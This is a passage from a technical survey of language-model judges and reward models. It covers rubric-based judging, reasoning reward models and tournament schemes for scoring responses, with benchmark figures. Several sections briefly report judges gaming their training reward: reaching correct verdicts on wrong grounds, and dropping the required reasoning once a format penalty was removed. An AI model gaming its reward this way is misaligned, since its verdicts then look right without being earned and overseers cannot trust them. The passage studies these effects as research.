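When votes share a rubric, they can also differ only in how the judge applies it. In *Judging in Latent Space*, a paper on compressing a judge's written evaluation, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Rubric-RM with one stored rubric per request. Five votes still raised its average on eight tests from 65.0% to 68.1%. As with DeepSeek-GRM, the gain from voting didn't depend on writing new criteria each time.

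Rubrics can also help judges that have no special training. In *OpenRubrics*, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% when it judged directly and 71.3% when it used rubrics from GPT-4.1-mini. Part of this gain may come from using a second model. More than two thirds of the total improvement came from two parts of RewardBench 2, one testing whether a response follows precise instructions and the other whether it stays on topic. Agreement with human annotators on HelpSteer3 rose only from 70.3% to 71.4%, and accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions fell from 89.6% to 79.6%.

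### Generated and human-written criteria

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how good model-written criteria are, using 1,147 pairs of responses with human preference labels. For each request, experts wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses. Judges then evaluated the pairs with no criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, or with the experts' criteria.

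| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Experts' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Self-written criteria added only about three points for the three strongest judges, while experts' criteria added more than 25. Some of the three points may come from reasoning rather than from the criteria, because the judges without criteria gave their verdicts without reasoning first. The gap between the two kinds of criteria is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident.

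Spending more computation on the rubric did not close the gap. Increasing the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8% and left Gemini-3-Flash at around 57%. Revising the rubric changed each judge's accuracy by at most about one percentage point, while just two expert criteria per question raised Gemini-3-Flash to 75.4%. Other kinds of revision may work better. For example, *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) has a model write and edit trial responses, compare them in pairs and use the results to improve the rubric over up to ten rounds.

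The generated rubrics failed mostly because they checked the wrong things. Across five methods of writing them, between 54% and 76% of the criteria matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. For example, one user asked for code to convert every SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The experts' rubric required a response to admit that covering all cases was unrealistic. The generated rubric required particular software libraries the user had never mentioned, and the judge rejected the honest response as incomplete. On safety questions, where the right response is often a refusal, Gemini-3-Flash was correct 25.3% of the time with its own criteria and 91.3% with the experts'.

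*RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness in model-written rubrics for health questions, where the rubrics captured some of the general intent but missed clinical detail. The model wrote better rubrics when it was shown experts' rubrics for similar questions, but reasoning before writing made its rubrics less similar to the experts'.

Liu and colleagues reached a different diagnosis after reading samples of DeepSeek-GRM's mistakes. The principles were usually right, but the model applied them incorrectly, especially when this required counting, matching patterns or expert knowledge. Putting the correct answer in the prompt raised accuracy on PPE's checkable questions from 59.8% to 91.6%. The two findings are compatible because the source of difficulty depends on the request. A maths answer should obviously be correct, but it is hard to tell whether it is, whereas with an ambiguous or impossible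 request it is hard to work out what a good response would do.

### Rewarding criteria for the verdicts they produce

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, tried to fix both problems. They argue that criteria based on the differences between two responses can miss requirements that both responses meet or both break. Their reward model, ReVeR, reasons about the request alone and then writes its rubric. A separate judge scores each response on its own and can run short Python programs to check anything countable. The score is

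number of hard rules met + (average score on the principles, from 0 to 100) / 101

The second term is always less than 1, so a response that meets more hard rules always scores higher, even if the other does better on the principles. One user asked for a college recommendation containing the letter p at least 15 times. One response contained 16 and the other 13. ReVeR counted them with a program and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a pairwise judge with the same rule in its rubric, had to count by reading and chose wrongly in all six.

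ReVeR has 4 billion parameters in each of its two parts. It averaged 68.1% on eleven benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Rubric-ARM and 65.8% for RRM-32B, which reasons at length without a rubric. Judging each response five times and averaging the scores raised ReVeR's average to 73.5%. Four of the benchmarks test instruction following, where explicit rules and programs help most. Reasoning models with 32 billion parameters did better on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

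Liu and Wang then trained the rubric writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to score the preferred response higher. Average accuracy rose by one point, but the rubrics became less like those of RubricBench's experts. On instruction-following questions, they covered 39.2% of the experts' criteria, down from 47.2%. Ties earned no reward, and graded principles produce fewer ties than pass-or-fail rules, so the writer shifted towards principles. It dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic qualities, such as accuracy.

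Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, found a related problem in a judge that writes a new rubric for each pair of responses. The judge lists the differences between the responses, decides which matter and turns those into criteria. Training it with a reward for the verdict alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered it on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to misleading style, from 73.5% to 71.8%. The rate of correct verdicts reached on the wrong grounds rose from 11.5% to 21.6%.

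Chen and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct verdict earned more when the judge's stated differences and criteria matched a reference list. Accuracy rose to 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, and correct verdicts on the wrong grounds fell to 5.1%. A language model wrote the reference lists, so "wrong grounds" here means that the judge's reasons differed from that model's. The result is still relevant to DeepSeek-GRM, whose reward also depends only on the final scores.

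These experiments mostly compare generated criteria with no criteria or with experts' criteria for the same question. They provide less evidence on whether generated criteria beat a fixed list that a developer uses for every question. The closest test is the version of DeepSeek-GRM that writes no principles, which was 2.4 points less accurate at temperature zero. If its prompt still contained the four general criteria, this difference measures what question-specific criteria add to a fixed list, but Liu and colleagues don't give the prompt.

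Combining criteria chosen by people with generated ones may work better than using either alone. CheckEval starts from general criteria chosen by people and generates specific ones from them. It recovered 53.8% of the experts' criteria, more than any of the other four methods that Zhang and colleagues tested. But with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, CheckEval was right on 53.8% of pairs, compared with 57.8% for OpenRubrics, whose rubrics are fully generated.

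## Reasoning at length before giving a verdict

A judge can also use its extra computation to write one long reasoning trace. By early 2025, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer, were doing much better at mathematics and code than chat models, and several groups tried to get the same improvement in judging. They largely succeeded in making judges better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but the judges improved much less at predicting which response people prefer. These judges use language models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have long surpassed.

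### Learning to reason from verdicts alone

Preference datasets record which response is better, but rarely contain a full argument for the choice. Paying people to write thousands of reasoning traces would be expensive, so developers rely on reinforcement learning, as in the second stage of DeepSeek-GRM's training. The judge writes several traces for each pair, and training makes those that end in the right verdict more likely.

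Guo, Chi and colleagues describe a simple example, Reward Reasoning Models (RRMs), in *Reward Reasoning Models* (2025). An earlier version of the paper, *Reward Reasoning Model*, gives the full recipe. RRMs compare two responses at a time and may not declare a tie. A correct verdict gets a reward of +1 and anything else gets −1. The model writes 16 reasoning traces for each pair. If 14 of them reach the right verdict, GRPO gives each of those a weight of 0.38 and each of the two wrong ones −2.65, so on an easy pair the update mainly discourages the occasional mistake. If only two traces are right, each of those gets 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so the update strongly encourages the two right ones.

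A judge that guesses is right half the time, so a trace can reach the right verdict by luck. This matters little over many pairs, because reasoning that is no better than guessing is penalized as often as it is rewarded. Bad reasoning that regularly matches the labels is a more serious problem, because it earns the same reward as good reasoning. *RIGHTDIFF* exposed this weakness in another judge that learned only from its verdicts.

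The training set contains about 420,000 pairs. Some 80,000 come from the Skywork-Reward collection, which mixes labels from people and from language models, and another 80,000 come from Tülu 3, an open training dataset. GPT-4o labelled 80,000 more. For the remaining 180,000, a program had checked the final answers and found one response correct and the other incorrect. The 32-billion-parameter RRM was trained on all four groups, and the 7-billion-parameter RRM on only the first three.

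Guo and colleagues built the RRMs from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so the models had seen plenty of example reasoning. The RRM training added no examples of how to judge, but its reinforcement learning changed how the models reasoned about responses. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 63.3% of RRM-32B's traces, up from 52.8% for its starting model, and the share of traces with phrases that signal a change of approach rose from 33.7% to 40.6%. The starting model tended to analyse one response, then the other, and sum up, while RRM-32B went back and forth between them. The phrase counts show a change in style, but not how often rechecking caught a real error.

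### The same judge with and without reasoning

To measure what the reasoning contributes, Guo and colleagues also trained answer-only judges, called DirectJudge, from the same starting models on the same data. The table compares the accuracy of the two kinds of judge on RewardBench.

| RewardBench category | DirectJudge-7B | RRM-7B | DirectJudge-32B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
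| Chat Hard | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Average | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

In the Reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, the larger judge's error rate fell from 9.1% to 1.7%. But its average score rose by only 0.8 points, because it lost 4.0 points on Chat Hard and 1.4 on Chat. Both judges' net gains come entirely from the Reasoning category. Without it, the average falls from 90.2% to 88.8% for the larger judge and from 80.4% to 79.6% for the smaller one. The smaller judge gained 10.5 points on Reasoning even though its training set left out the pairs with checked answers, so the gain doesn't depend on them.

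Reasoning at length probably helps a judge more with mathematics than with comparing advice. A reasoning judge can redo a calculation and compare results, while an answer-only judge has to notice a wrong step in a single pass. Calculation can't settle which of two pieces of advice is more helpful, and long reasoning may lead the judge to give a minor flaw more weight than a person would.

RewardBench may exaggerate some of these differences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 decided the right answers for some Chat Hard prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. The RRMs and DirectJudge both learned partly from GPT-4o's labels, but an answer-only judge may copy GPT-4o's preferences more directly. If so, part of RRM-32B's deficit on Chat Hard reflects lower agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. A judge could also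 pick the right response to the mathematics questions from its format, because the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and the incorrect ones put it after a heading. On PandaLM Test, where the labels come from people, reasoning raised agreement by two to three points at both model sizes.

Other tests show much the same split between correctness and preference. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their larger J1 judge from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. On PPE, training raised its agreement with people's choices from 65.9% to 66.3%, and its accuracy on pairs with checkable answers from 65.7% to 72.9%. A Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored 66.1% and 71.1%. Learning to reason added five to seven points on correctness and less than half a point on human preference.

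Wang and colleagues trained both a scalar model and a reasoning judge on their full dataset of more than 40,000 human-labelled pairs. On RM-Bench, the judge was more accurate than the scalar model by 8.7 points on mathematics and 8.9 points on code. On chat and safety, the two were within a point of each other. This comparison is less controlled than the one with DirectJudge because the two reward models started from different language models.

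### Does a longer trace give a better verdict?

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of length by limiting how much the RRMs could write. When a trace reached the limit, they cut it off and prompted the model for a verdict. They allowed only 100 tokens, or word fragments, for the verdict, so that the model couldn't continue reasoning there. RRM-32B had never needed that many to state a verdict on RewardBench. Raising the limit improved accuracy for RRMs of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

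The result shows that the later parts of a trace affect the verdict. The experiment only interrupted traces, so it didn't test whether a judge benefits from writing more than it normally would. Some of the loss at low limits may come from the interruption itself, because the RRMs had learned to give a verdict after finishing their reasoning. A judge trained to be brief might do better with the same number of tokens.

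In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) compare one long trace with many short ones more directly. They had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, judge each of about 10,000 human-labelled pairs ten times. They discarded the pairs it never judged correctly, leaving about 6,000, and kept the longest correct trace for each. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate these traces and then improved it with GRPO. For comparison, they trained a second judge on the short explanations that QwQ-32B gives after its long reasoning, and a scalar model on the same pairs. The last column of the table gives the average number of tokens written per pair on RM-Bench.

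| Reward model | RM-Bench | RewardBench | HelpSteer3 (human labels) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 68.3% | 78.1% | 71.9% | – |
| Short explanation, one verdict | 67.5% | 78.3% | 72.0% | 401 |
| Short explanation, 16 votes | 68.6% | 79.3% | 72.2% | 6,341 |
| Long trace, imitation only | 75.2% | 85.4% | 71.5% | 3,229 |
| Long trace, imitation then GRPO | 75.1% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 1,799 |

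On RM-Bench, one long trace was 6.5 points more accurate than a vote over sixteen short explanations and used less than a third as many tokens. Reinforcement learning can't explain this lead, since the judge that only imitated long traces did just as well. The short explanations came from the same model as the long traces, so the difference was that they left out the intermediate reasoning. Sixteen short explanations can share a mistake that none is long enough to uncover. But on HelpSteer3's human preferences, the lead over voting was only 1.1 points.

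The *Think-RM* results also qualify those from DirectJudge. On Chat Hard, the long-trace judge scored 77.9%, compared with 66.9% for the scalar model and 63.7% for the short-trace judge with sixteen votes. One reason may be that the reward models in this comparison learned from only about 6,000 pairs, while DirectJudge learned from hundreds of thousands. With so few examples, a scalar model may not learn what distinguishes the responses in Chat Hard, so reasoning can help more.

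GRPO shortened these traces by 44% on RM-Bench with almost no change in accuracy, and on the other two tests accuracy rose as the traces became shorter. Much of what the judge had learned to write by imitation was evidently unnecessary. But when Hong and colleagues trained a version on the shortest correct traces instead of the longest, it was less accurate on every test. The longest traces probably contain more of the checking that the judge needs to learn, along with a lot of repetition that reinforcement learning can remove later.

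Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, report that accuracy rises steadily with the number of reasoning tokens. They prompted existing reasoning models to act as judges, without training them for it. They tested the judges mainly on ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions to math problems in which people had marked the first wrong step, if any. Its F1 score penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

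Kim and colleagues increased the computation either by having the judge read the whole solution eight times and vote, or by having it examine each step separately, with the earlier steps as context. Solutions had 7.6 steps on average, so the two methods used about the same amount of computation. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, a single reading scored 75.5, voting scored 77.8 and examining each step scored 78.6. Examining each step eight times and voting on it scored 82.8. A scalar model with 72 billion parameters, trained specifically to find wrong steps, scored 78.3.

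The extra tokens in this experiment came from making more judgements rather than from a longer trace, so the result is better evidence for judging one step at a time than for longer traces in general. The method also helped Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training, raising its score from 45.0 to 60.0. That was still well below what the reasoning model of the same size scored with a single reading.

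Kim and colleagues then tested whether computation is better used for judging responses or for generating more of them. With the same amount of computation, choosing among 8 responses with a reasoning judge gave results 4.3% to 6.6% better than choosing among 64 with reward models that write no reasoning. The test problems were mostly mathematics, where reasoning judges have their largest advantage.

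### Directing the reasoning

The judge in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first classifies a request as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes and applies weighted criteria, as DeepSeek-GRM does, and also explains why it chose them. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and then compares the responses with its solution. The best version scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions and 74.1% on code, compared with 73% and 63% for the best earlier models.

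Even with a separate procedure for chat, the choice of starting model involved a trade-off. Chen and colleagues trained one series of judges from ordinary Qwen chat models and another from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason. At all three sizes, the reasoning-based judges did better on RM-Bench and worse on the preferences in RMB. With 32 billion parameters, the reasoning-based judge scored 83.9% on RM-Bench and 69.8% on RMB, while the chat-based judge scored 79.1% and 73.0%. With 7 billion, the reasoning-based judge was 11.3 points worse on RMB. Training also differed, since only the chat-based judges began by imitating judgements from stronger models, which may have helped them on ordinary requests.

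A judge that tries to assess everything at once may not examine any one thing closely. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by splitting the work into two turns. In the first, the judge picks a few criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, from a list of nine and notes possible problems in each response. In the second, it rereads the responses with those problems in mind and gives a verdict. On RM-Bench, the judge picked 2.5 criteria on average and chose safety for 91% of the safety questions.

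Jiao and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 84.2% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 81.7% for RRM-32B. Their judge used a newer starting model and different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of the second turn's value. Their tests with parts of the method removed are more informative. Without the second turn, accuracy on RMB fell by 3.7 points because the judge gave too much weight to small flaws it had noted in the first turn. With two turns but no choice of criteria, accuracy fell by up to 2.8 points.

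The researchers also trained versions with one, three and four turns, but accuracy on all three benchmarks was highest with two. They suspect that a judge that keeps rechecking starts to find errors that aren't there. This need not conflict with the steady gains Kim and colleagues saw from extra judgements, because those judgements covered different steps or started afresh. Here, each extra turn builds on what the judge has already written, including its mistakes.

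Training this judge also showed that rewarding correct verdicts doesn't guarantee any reasoning. Jiao and colleagues heavily penalize departures from the two-turn format. When they removed this penalty, the judge learned to skip the reasoning and output only a verdict. Chen and colleagues saw little difference when they added a reward for following the format, which they attribute to their judge having already learned it by imitation.

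A judge can reason at length and still be swayed by which response comes first. To counter this, Whitehouse and colleagues trained a version of J1 that earned a reward only if it chose the better response in both orders. The table compares three 8-billion-parameter judges, all trained on the same pairs, using PPE's checkable answers. Order cannot affect the pointwise judge, but that judge can produce ties.

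| J1 judge with 8 billion parameters | Right in one fixed order | Right in both orders | Verdict changes, or tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, rewarded for each correct verdict | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Pairwise, rewarded only if right in both orders | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Pointwise | – | 53.8% | 9.4% |

The stricter reward made the judge more consistent but slightly less accurate in the usual test, which presents the responses in one fixed order. The pointwise judge was right far more often than the pairwise judges by the strict measure, which counts ties as errors. If its ties had been broken at random, it would have scored about 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judges in one order, so its advantage is in consistency. A developer who asks for one verdict per pair gets similar accuracy from either kind of judge, but the pairwise judge's errors depend partly on the arbitrary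 order of the responses.

### Starting from a model that already reasons

Most of these projects gave the judge some reasoning ability before reinforcement learning began. The RRMs got it from DeepSeek-R1. Hong and colleagues used traces from QwQ-32B. Chen and colleagues had their ordinary Qwen models imitate about 8,700 judgements by stronger models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They report that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the models' full reasoning ability.

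Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA ran into a stronger form of this problem when they applied an approach similar to DeepSeek-GRM's to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their judge scored 72.5% on RM-Bench and 53.4% on JudgeBench, while a scalar model built from the same Llama model on the same data scored 78.5% and 68.9%. Writing out reasoning had made the reward model worse. They then switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a smaller model that NVIDIA had derived from that Llama model and trained to reason, and the judge's scores rose to 82.7% and 75.1%. The reasoning model's advantage was largest on problems that need working out. On JudgeBench's coding questions, accuracy was 76.2% with the reasoning model and 45.2% with the ordinary one. On RM-Bench's safety questions, the ordinary model was slightly ahead.

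Wang and colleagues concluded that the method needs a model that already reasons before responding. J1, by Whitehouse and colleagues, is a counterexample. It also started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, used no example traces, and scored 82.7% on RM-Bench, the same as NVIDIA's judge built on a reasoning model. J1 learned to write criteria, produce its own reference answers and recheck the responses. Its traces were fairly short, however, settling at around 500 tokens in the 8-billion-parameter version.

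The training data may explain why one attempt worked and the other failed. J1 learned from 22,000 artificial pairs, each built to contain a clearly worse response. For mathematics, the worse response was a solution with the wrong answer. For general requests, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, so the response missed what the user had asked for. NVIDIA's judge instead had to predict people's helpfulness rating for each response and how strongly they preferred one over the other, and it lost reward in proportion to its error. That target is noisier, and a judge that reasons poorly at first may learn little from it. Jiao and colleagues also found that asking the judge to predict a graded preference worked worse than rewarding it for picking the right response. Neither NVIDIA nor Whitehouse and colleagues tested the other's data, so this explanation is a guess.

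Prior reasoning ability helps, but an early test at DeepSeek suggested that it may not be enough to make a model a good judge without further training. In results that Guo and colleagues reproduce, DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.9% on RewardBench, slightly below the 86.0% of the much smaller DeepSeek-GRM. DeepSeek-R1 was far ahead in the Reasoning category, with 95.6% against 83.8%. However, it was behind on safety, with 73.3% against 88.0%, and trailed by 4.6 points on Chat Hard.

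DeepSeek-R1 did better in later tests by Whitehouse and colleagues, scoring 90.6% on RewardBench, nearly six points higher than in the earlier results. The difference probably comes from how the two teams prompted the model and selected the questions, which is a reason to be cautious about any single score for an untrained judge. DeepSeek-R1 beat the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge on every other test they used, including RM-Bench, where it scored 88.6%.

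Smaller reasoning models still benefited from learning to judge. Learning to reason in general from DeepSeek-R1's traces did not teach a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compare two responses reliably. On JudgeBench, it judged 46.0% of pairs correctly in both orders, compared with 48.6% for ordinary Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 60.0% for J1.

DeepSeek-R1's advantage was again mostly in recognising correct answers. On PPE's checkable questions, it scored 76.5%, compared with 66.7% for a 27-billion-parameter scalar model that DeepSeek had trained. On PPE's human preferences, the scalar model scored 68.3% and DeepSeek-R1 68.0%.

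## Scoring many responses from pairwise comparisons

Many reasoning judges can compare only two responses at a time. RRMs, for example, accept exactly two, which leaves room in the prompt and output for a long reasoning trace. But GRPO needs a score for every response in a group, and best-of-N needs one winner out of N. Developers get these by combining the results of many comparisons, so they have to decide how many to run and which responses to pair.

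### Knockouts and round robins

Suppose the policy has written eight responses. In a knockout, the developer pairs them at random, the judge picks a winner from each pair, and the winners go on to the next round. Each comparison removes one response, so finding the winner takes seven comparisons. In a round robin, the judge compares every response with every other, which takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 comparisons. With 32 responses, a knockout takes 31 comparisons and a round robin takes 496.

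With five votes per comparison, a knockout among eight responses takes 35 judgements and a round robin takes 140. Showing each pair in both orders doubles both totals.

A knockout tournament finds a winner with few comparisons but ranks the other responses poorly. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best of eight responses would reach the final only 57% of the time, because the random draw often puts it in the same half as the best one. The four responses that lose in the first round all tie. The poor ranking matters for GRPO, which uses every response's score, but not for best-of-N, which uses only the winner.

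### Turning wins into rewards

The simplest reward is the win rate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, define it for a round robin as

win rate = number of other responses beaten / (N − 1)

If the eight responses win 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, their win rates run from 1 down to 0. GRPO then gives the best response a weight of 1.53, the next 1.09, and the worst −1.53.

RRMs use Elo ratings, which come from chess. All responses start with the same rating, and after each comparison the loser gives points to the winner:

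expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

new R_A = R_A + K × (actual result − expected result)

The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the adjustment. If A and B both start at 1000 and K is 32, the winner moves to 1016 and the loser to 984. The ratings change more when the lower-rated response wins. The expected result is the Bradley-Terry win probability, with the ratings on a different scale.

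*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) points out that ratings updated in this way depend on the order of the comparisons. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to all the results at once removes this dependence. After a complete round robin, the fitted strengths rank the responses exactly as their win counts do, so ratings add little. Ratings are more useful when responses have faced different opponents, because beating a strong response then counts for more than beating a weak one.

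To train a policy with GRPO, *Reward Reasoning Model* compared each of eight responses with four randomly chosen opponents and used the Elo ratings as rewards. It reports that this took 4 × 8 = 32 comparisons, which is more than the 28 in a full round robin. Using four opponents per response requires fewer comparisons than a full round robin only for groups of ten or more.

Zhang and colleagues prefer relative rewards because pointwise scores of similar responses tend to bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. They found that a judge's random variation can be as large as the differences between responses, and GRPO magnifies this noise when it divides by a small standard deviation. Ranking doesn't fully solve this problem, because *ArenaRL* converts the final ranks into evenly spaced rewards. A group of eight always gets weights from 1.53 to −1.53, even if the responses are equally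 good and the judge ordered them by chance.

### Whether a round robin is worth the cost

The RRM paper tests both schemes on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. An older model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, wrote eight candidate responses to each problem. The table shows how often the chosen response was correct and how many judgements a full round robin requires.

| Scheme | Judgements per problem | RRM-7B | RRM-32B |
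|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Round robin with Elo | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Knockout, 8 votes per comparison | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Round robin with Elo, 8 votes per comparison | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

Taking the most common answer, with no judge, gave 86.8%. A perfect judge would have reached 91.7%, because the other problems had no correct candidate. With RRM-32B, seven judgements achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement, and the round robin's 217 additional judgements added half a percentage point. The round robin is hardly worth the extra computation for choosing a winner on problems like these.

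A round robin could be more valuable in training, where every response needs a reward. Zhang and colleagues trained travel-planning agents with five schemes. They tested the agents on 250 requests, and two language-model judges compared the agents' responses with reference answers from stronger models. Before reinforcement learning, the agent won 16.4% of these comparisons.

| Scheme used in training | Comparisons for 8 responses | Win rate after training |
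|---|---|---|
| Every response against one reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The Swiss system pairs responses with equal records and eliminates none, while double elimination drops a response after two losses. The seeded knockout first compares seven responses with the eighth, which the policy wrote at temperature zero, and then uses the results to keep strong responses apart in the early rounds. Zhang and colleagues found that random pairings often eliminated good responses early. The seeded knockout used half as many comparisons as the round robin and did about as well. With only 250 requests, though, differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

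In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write research reports. They scored the reports by running several knockouts, each with a new random draw, and adding up each report's wins. After one pass through the training data, the policy trained with three knockouts (21 comparisons) scored 52.3, while the policies trained with four knockouts and with round-robin win rates each scored 46.3. After a second pass, the policy trained with four knockouts scored 55.0 and the one trained with three scored 47.8. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the same judge model supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so these results can't establish which scheme is best.

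NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) arranged the responses in a ring and compared each one only with its neighbours, so eight responses needed eight comparisons. The judge saw each response once in each position, which reduced the effect of position bias. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) returned to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal.

### When verdicts form a cycle

Pairwise verdicts can be intransitive, meaning that the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier research found this to be common, especially with weaker judges. One of the studies it cites found more intransitivity among responses of similar quality. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and smaller judges and found that pairwise verdicts were more accurate but less transitive when the judge reasoned first.

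In a knockout between A, B and C, one response sits out the first match, and with this cycle that response always wins the knockout, so the draw alone decides the result. If A plays B first, for example, A wins and then loses to C. In a round robin, each response wins once, so all three get the same win rate, which fairly summarizes the judge's verdicts. Sequential Elo ratings would be close but not quite equal.

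Comparing every response with a single reference hides the cycle. If A is the reference, C looks best and B worst, but if B is the reference, A looks best and C worst. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends tournaments instead of a single reference for this reason.

Cycles seem to have little effect when the task is to find a correct answer. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) ran knockout tournaments between eight candidate answers to each mathematics, science or chess problem. Between 89% and 98% of triples were transitive, and redrawing the bracket five times changed the results little. Most problems had several correct candidates, so a correct one could lose early without affecting the outcome. The draw would matter more if only one response in eight was good.

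### More candidates or better judging

A developer can use extra computation to generate more candidates or to make each comparison more reliable. A formula from *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) relates the two in a knockout. Let p be the share of correct responses entering a round, and let c be the chance that the judge picks the correct response when only one of the two is correct. If the candidates are independent, the share after the round is

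p² + 2p(1 − p)c = p + (2c − 1)p(1 − p)

Suppose 30% of the responses are correct and the judge picks a correct response over an incorrect one with probability c = 80%. The winner of a knockout tournament is correct 72% of the time with eight candidates and 92% of the time with 32. Raising c to 85% while keeping eight candidates gives 78%. Adding candidates seems to help more here, but only because the judge is better than chance on this question. If c is 40%, every round lowers the share of correct responses, and the winner of eight is correct only 19% of the time.

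*Reward Reasoning Model* tested how well reward models choose a correct answer from 32 candidates per question. The questions came from three PPE sets with checkable answers, covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Using a knockout, RRM-32B chose a correct candidate 77.4% of the time with one verdict per comparison and 79.7% with five votes. RRM-7B improved from 66.8% to 68.2%. An older scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scored 55.8%. On single pairs from the same sets, five votes raised RRM-32B's accuracy by only 1.0 point. Its larger gain of 2.3 points in the knockout may reflect the five rounds a candidate has to win, although RRM-7B gained less in the knockout than on single pairs.

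The choice of questions for the judge also affects accuracy. Guan and Du found that asking the same general question five times per match, instead of once, added 0.7 to 3.2 points of accuracy. Replacing the five identical questions with five about different aspects, such as logical soundness, added another 2.0 to 13.3 points. Some of that gain may come from the aspect prompts' instructions on how to check a solution. With only one general verdict per match, the knockout was sometimes less accurate than choosing the most common answer. On the HMMT mathematics competition, the knockout chose a correct solution by Gemini-3.1-Pro 47.3% of the time, while the most common answer was correct 50.5% of the time.

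Generating more candidates can also make the final choice less accurate. Suppose that 30% of responses are correct, 65% are wrong in ways the judge notices, and 5% are wrong in a way that the judge prefers to a correct answer. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the candidates include at least one correct response and no misleading ones, which has probability 0.95^N − 0.65^N. This probability is 30% for one candidate, peaks at 66% for six, and falls to 44% for sixteen and 19% for 32. Voting over repeated judgments wouldn't help, because the judge would make the same mistake every time.

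In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) study this effect in a mathematical model. The task is to predict a number that is a weighted sum of some inputs plus noise. A statistical method, Bayesian linear regression, learns from examples and draws N independent answers from a bell curve. The judge has its own weights, which may be wrong, and scores an answer by how close it is to the one those weights give:

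r = −(sampled answer − judge's answer)²

One sampled answer is then selected with probability proportional to e^(r/T). At T = 0, this is ordinary best-of-N, and higher values of T make the selection more random. The error is the squared distance between the selected answer and the true one.

If the judge's weights are close to the true ones, the error keeps falling as N grows. With exactly the right weights and T = 0, it eventually falls in proportion to 1/N². If the weights are far enough off, the error falls at first and then rises. For fairly high T, Halder and Pehlevan calculate the turning point as

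best N ≈ (4/3) × t* / (t* − t)

Here t is T divided by twice the variance of the sampled answers, and t* is a threshold that tends to rise as the judge gets worse. If t is half of t*, the best number of candidates is about three. If t is above t*, selection is random enough that more candidates always help.

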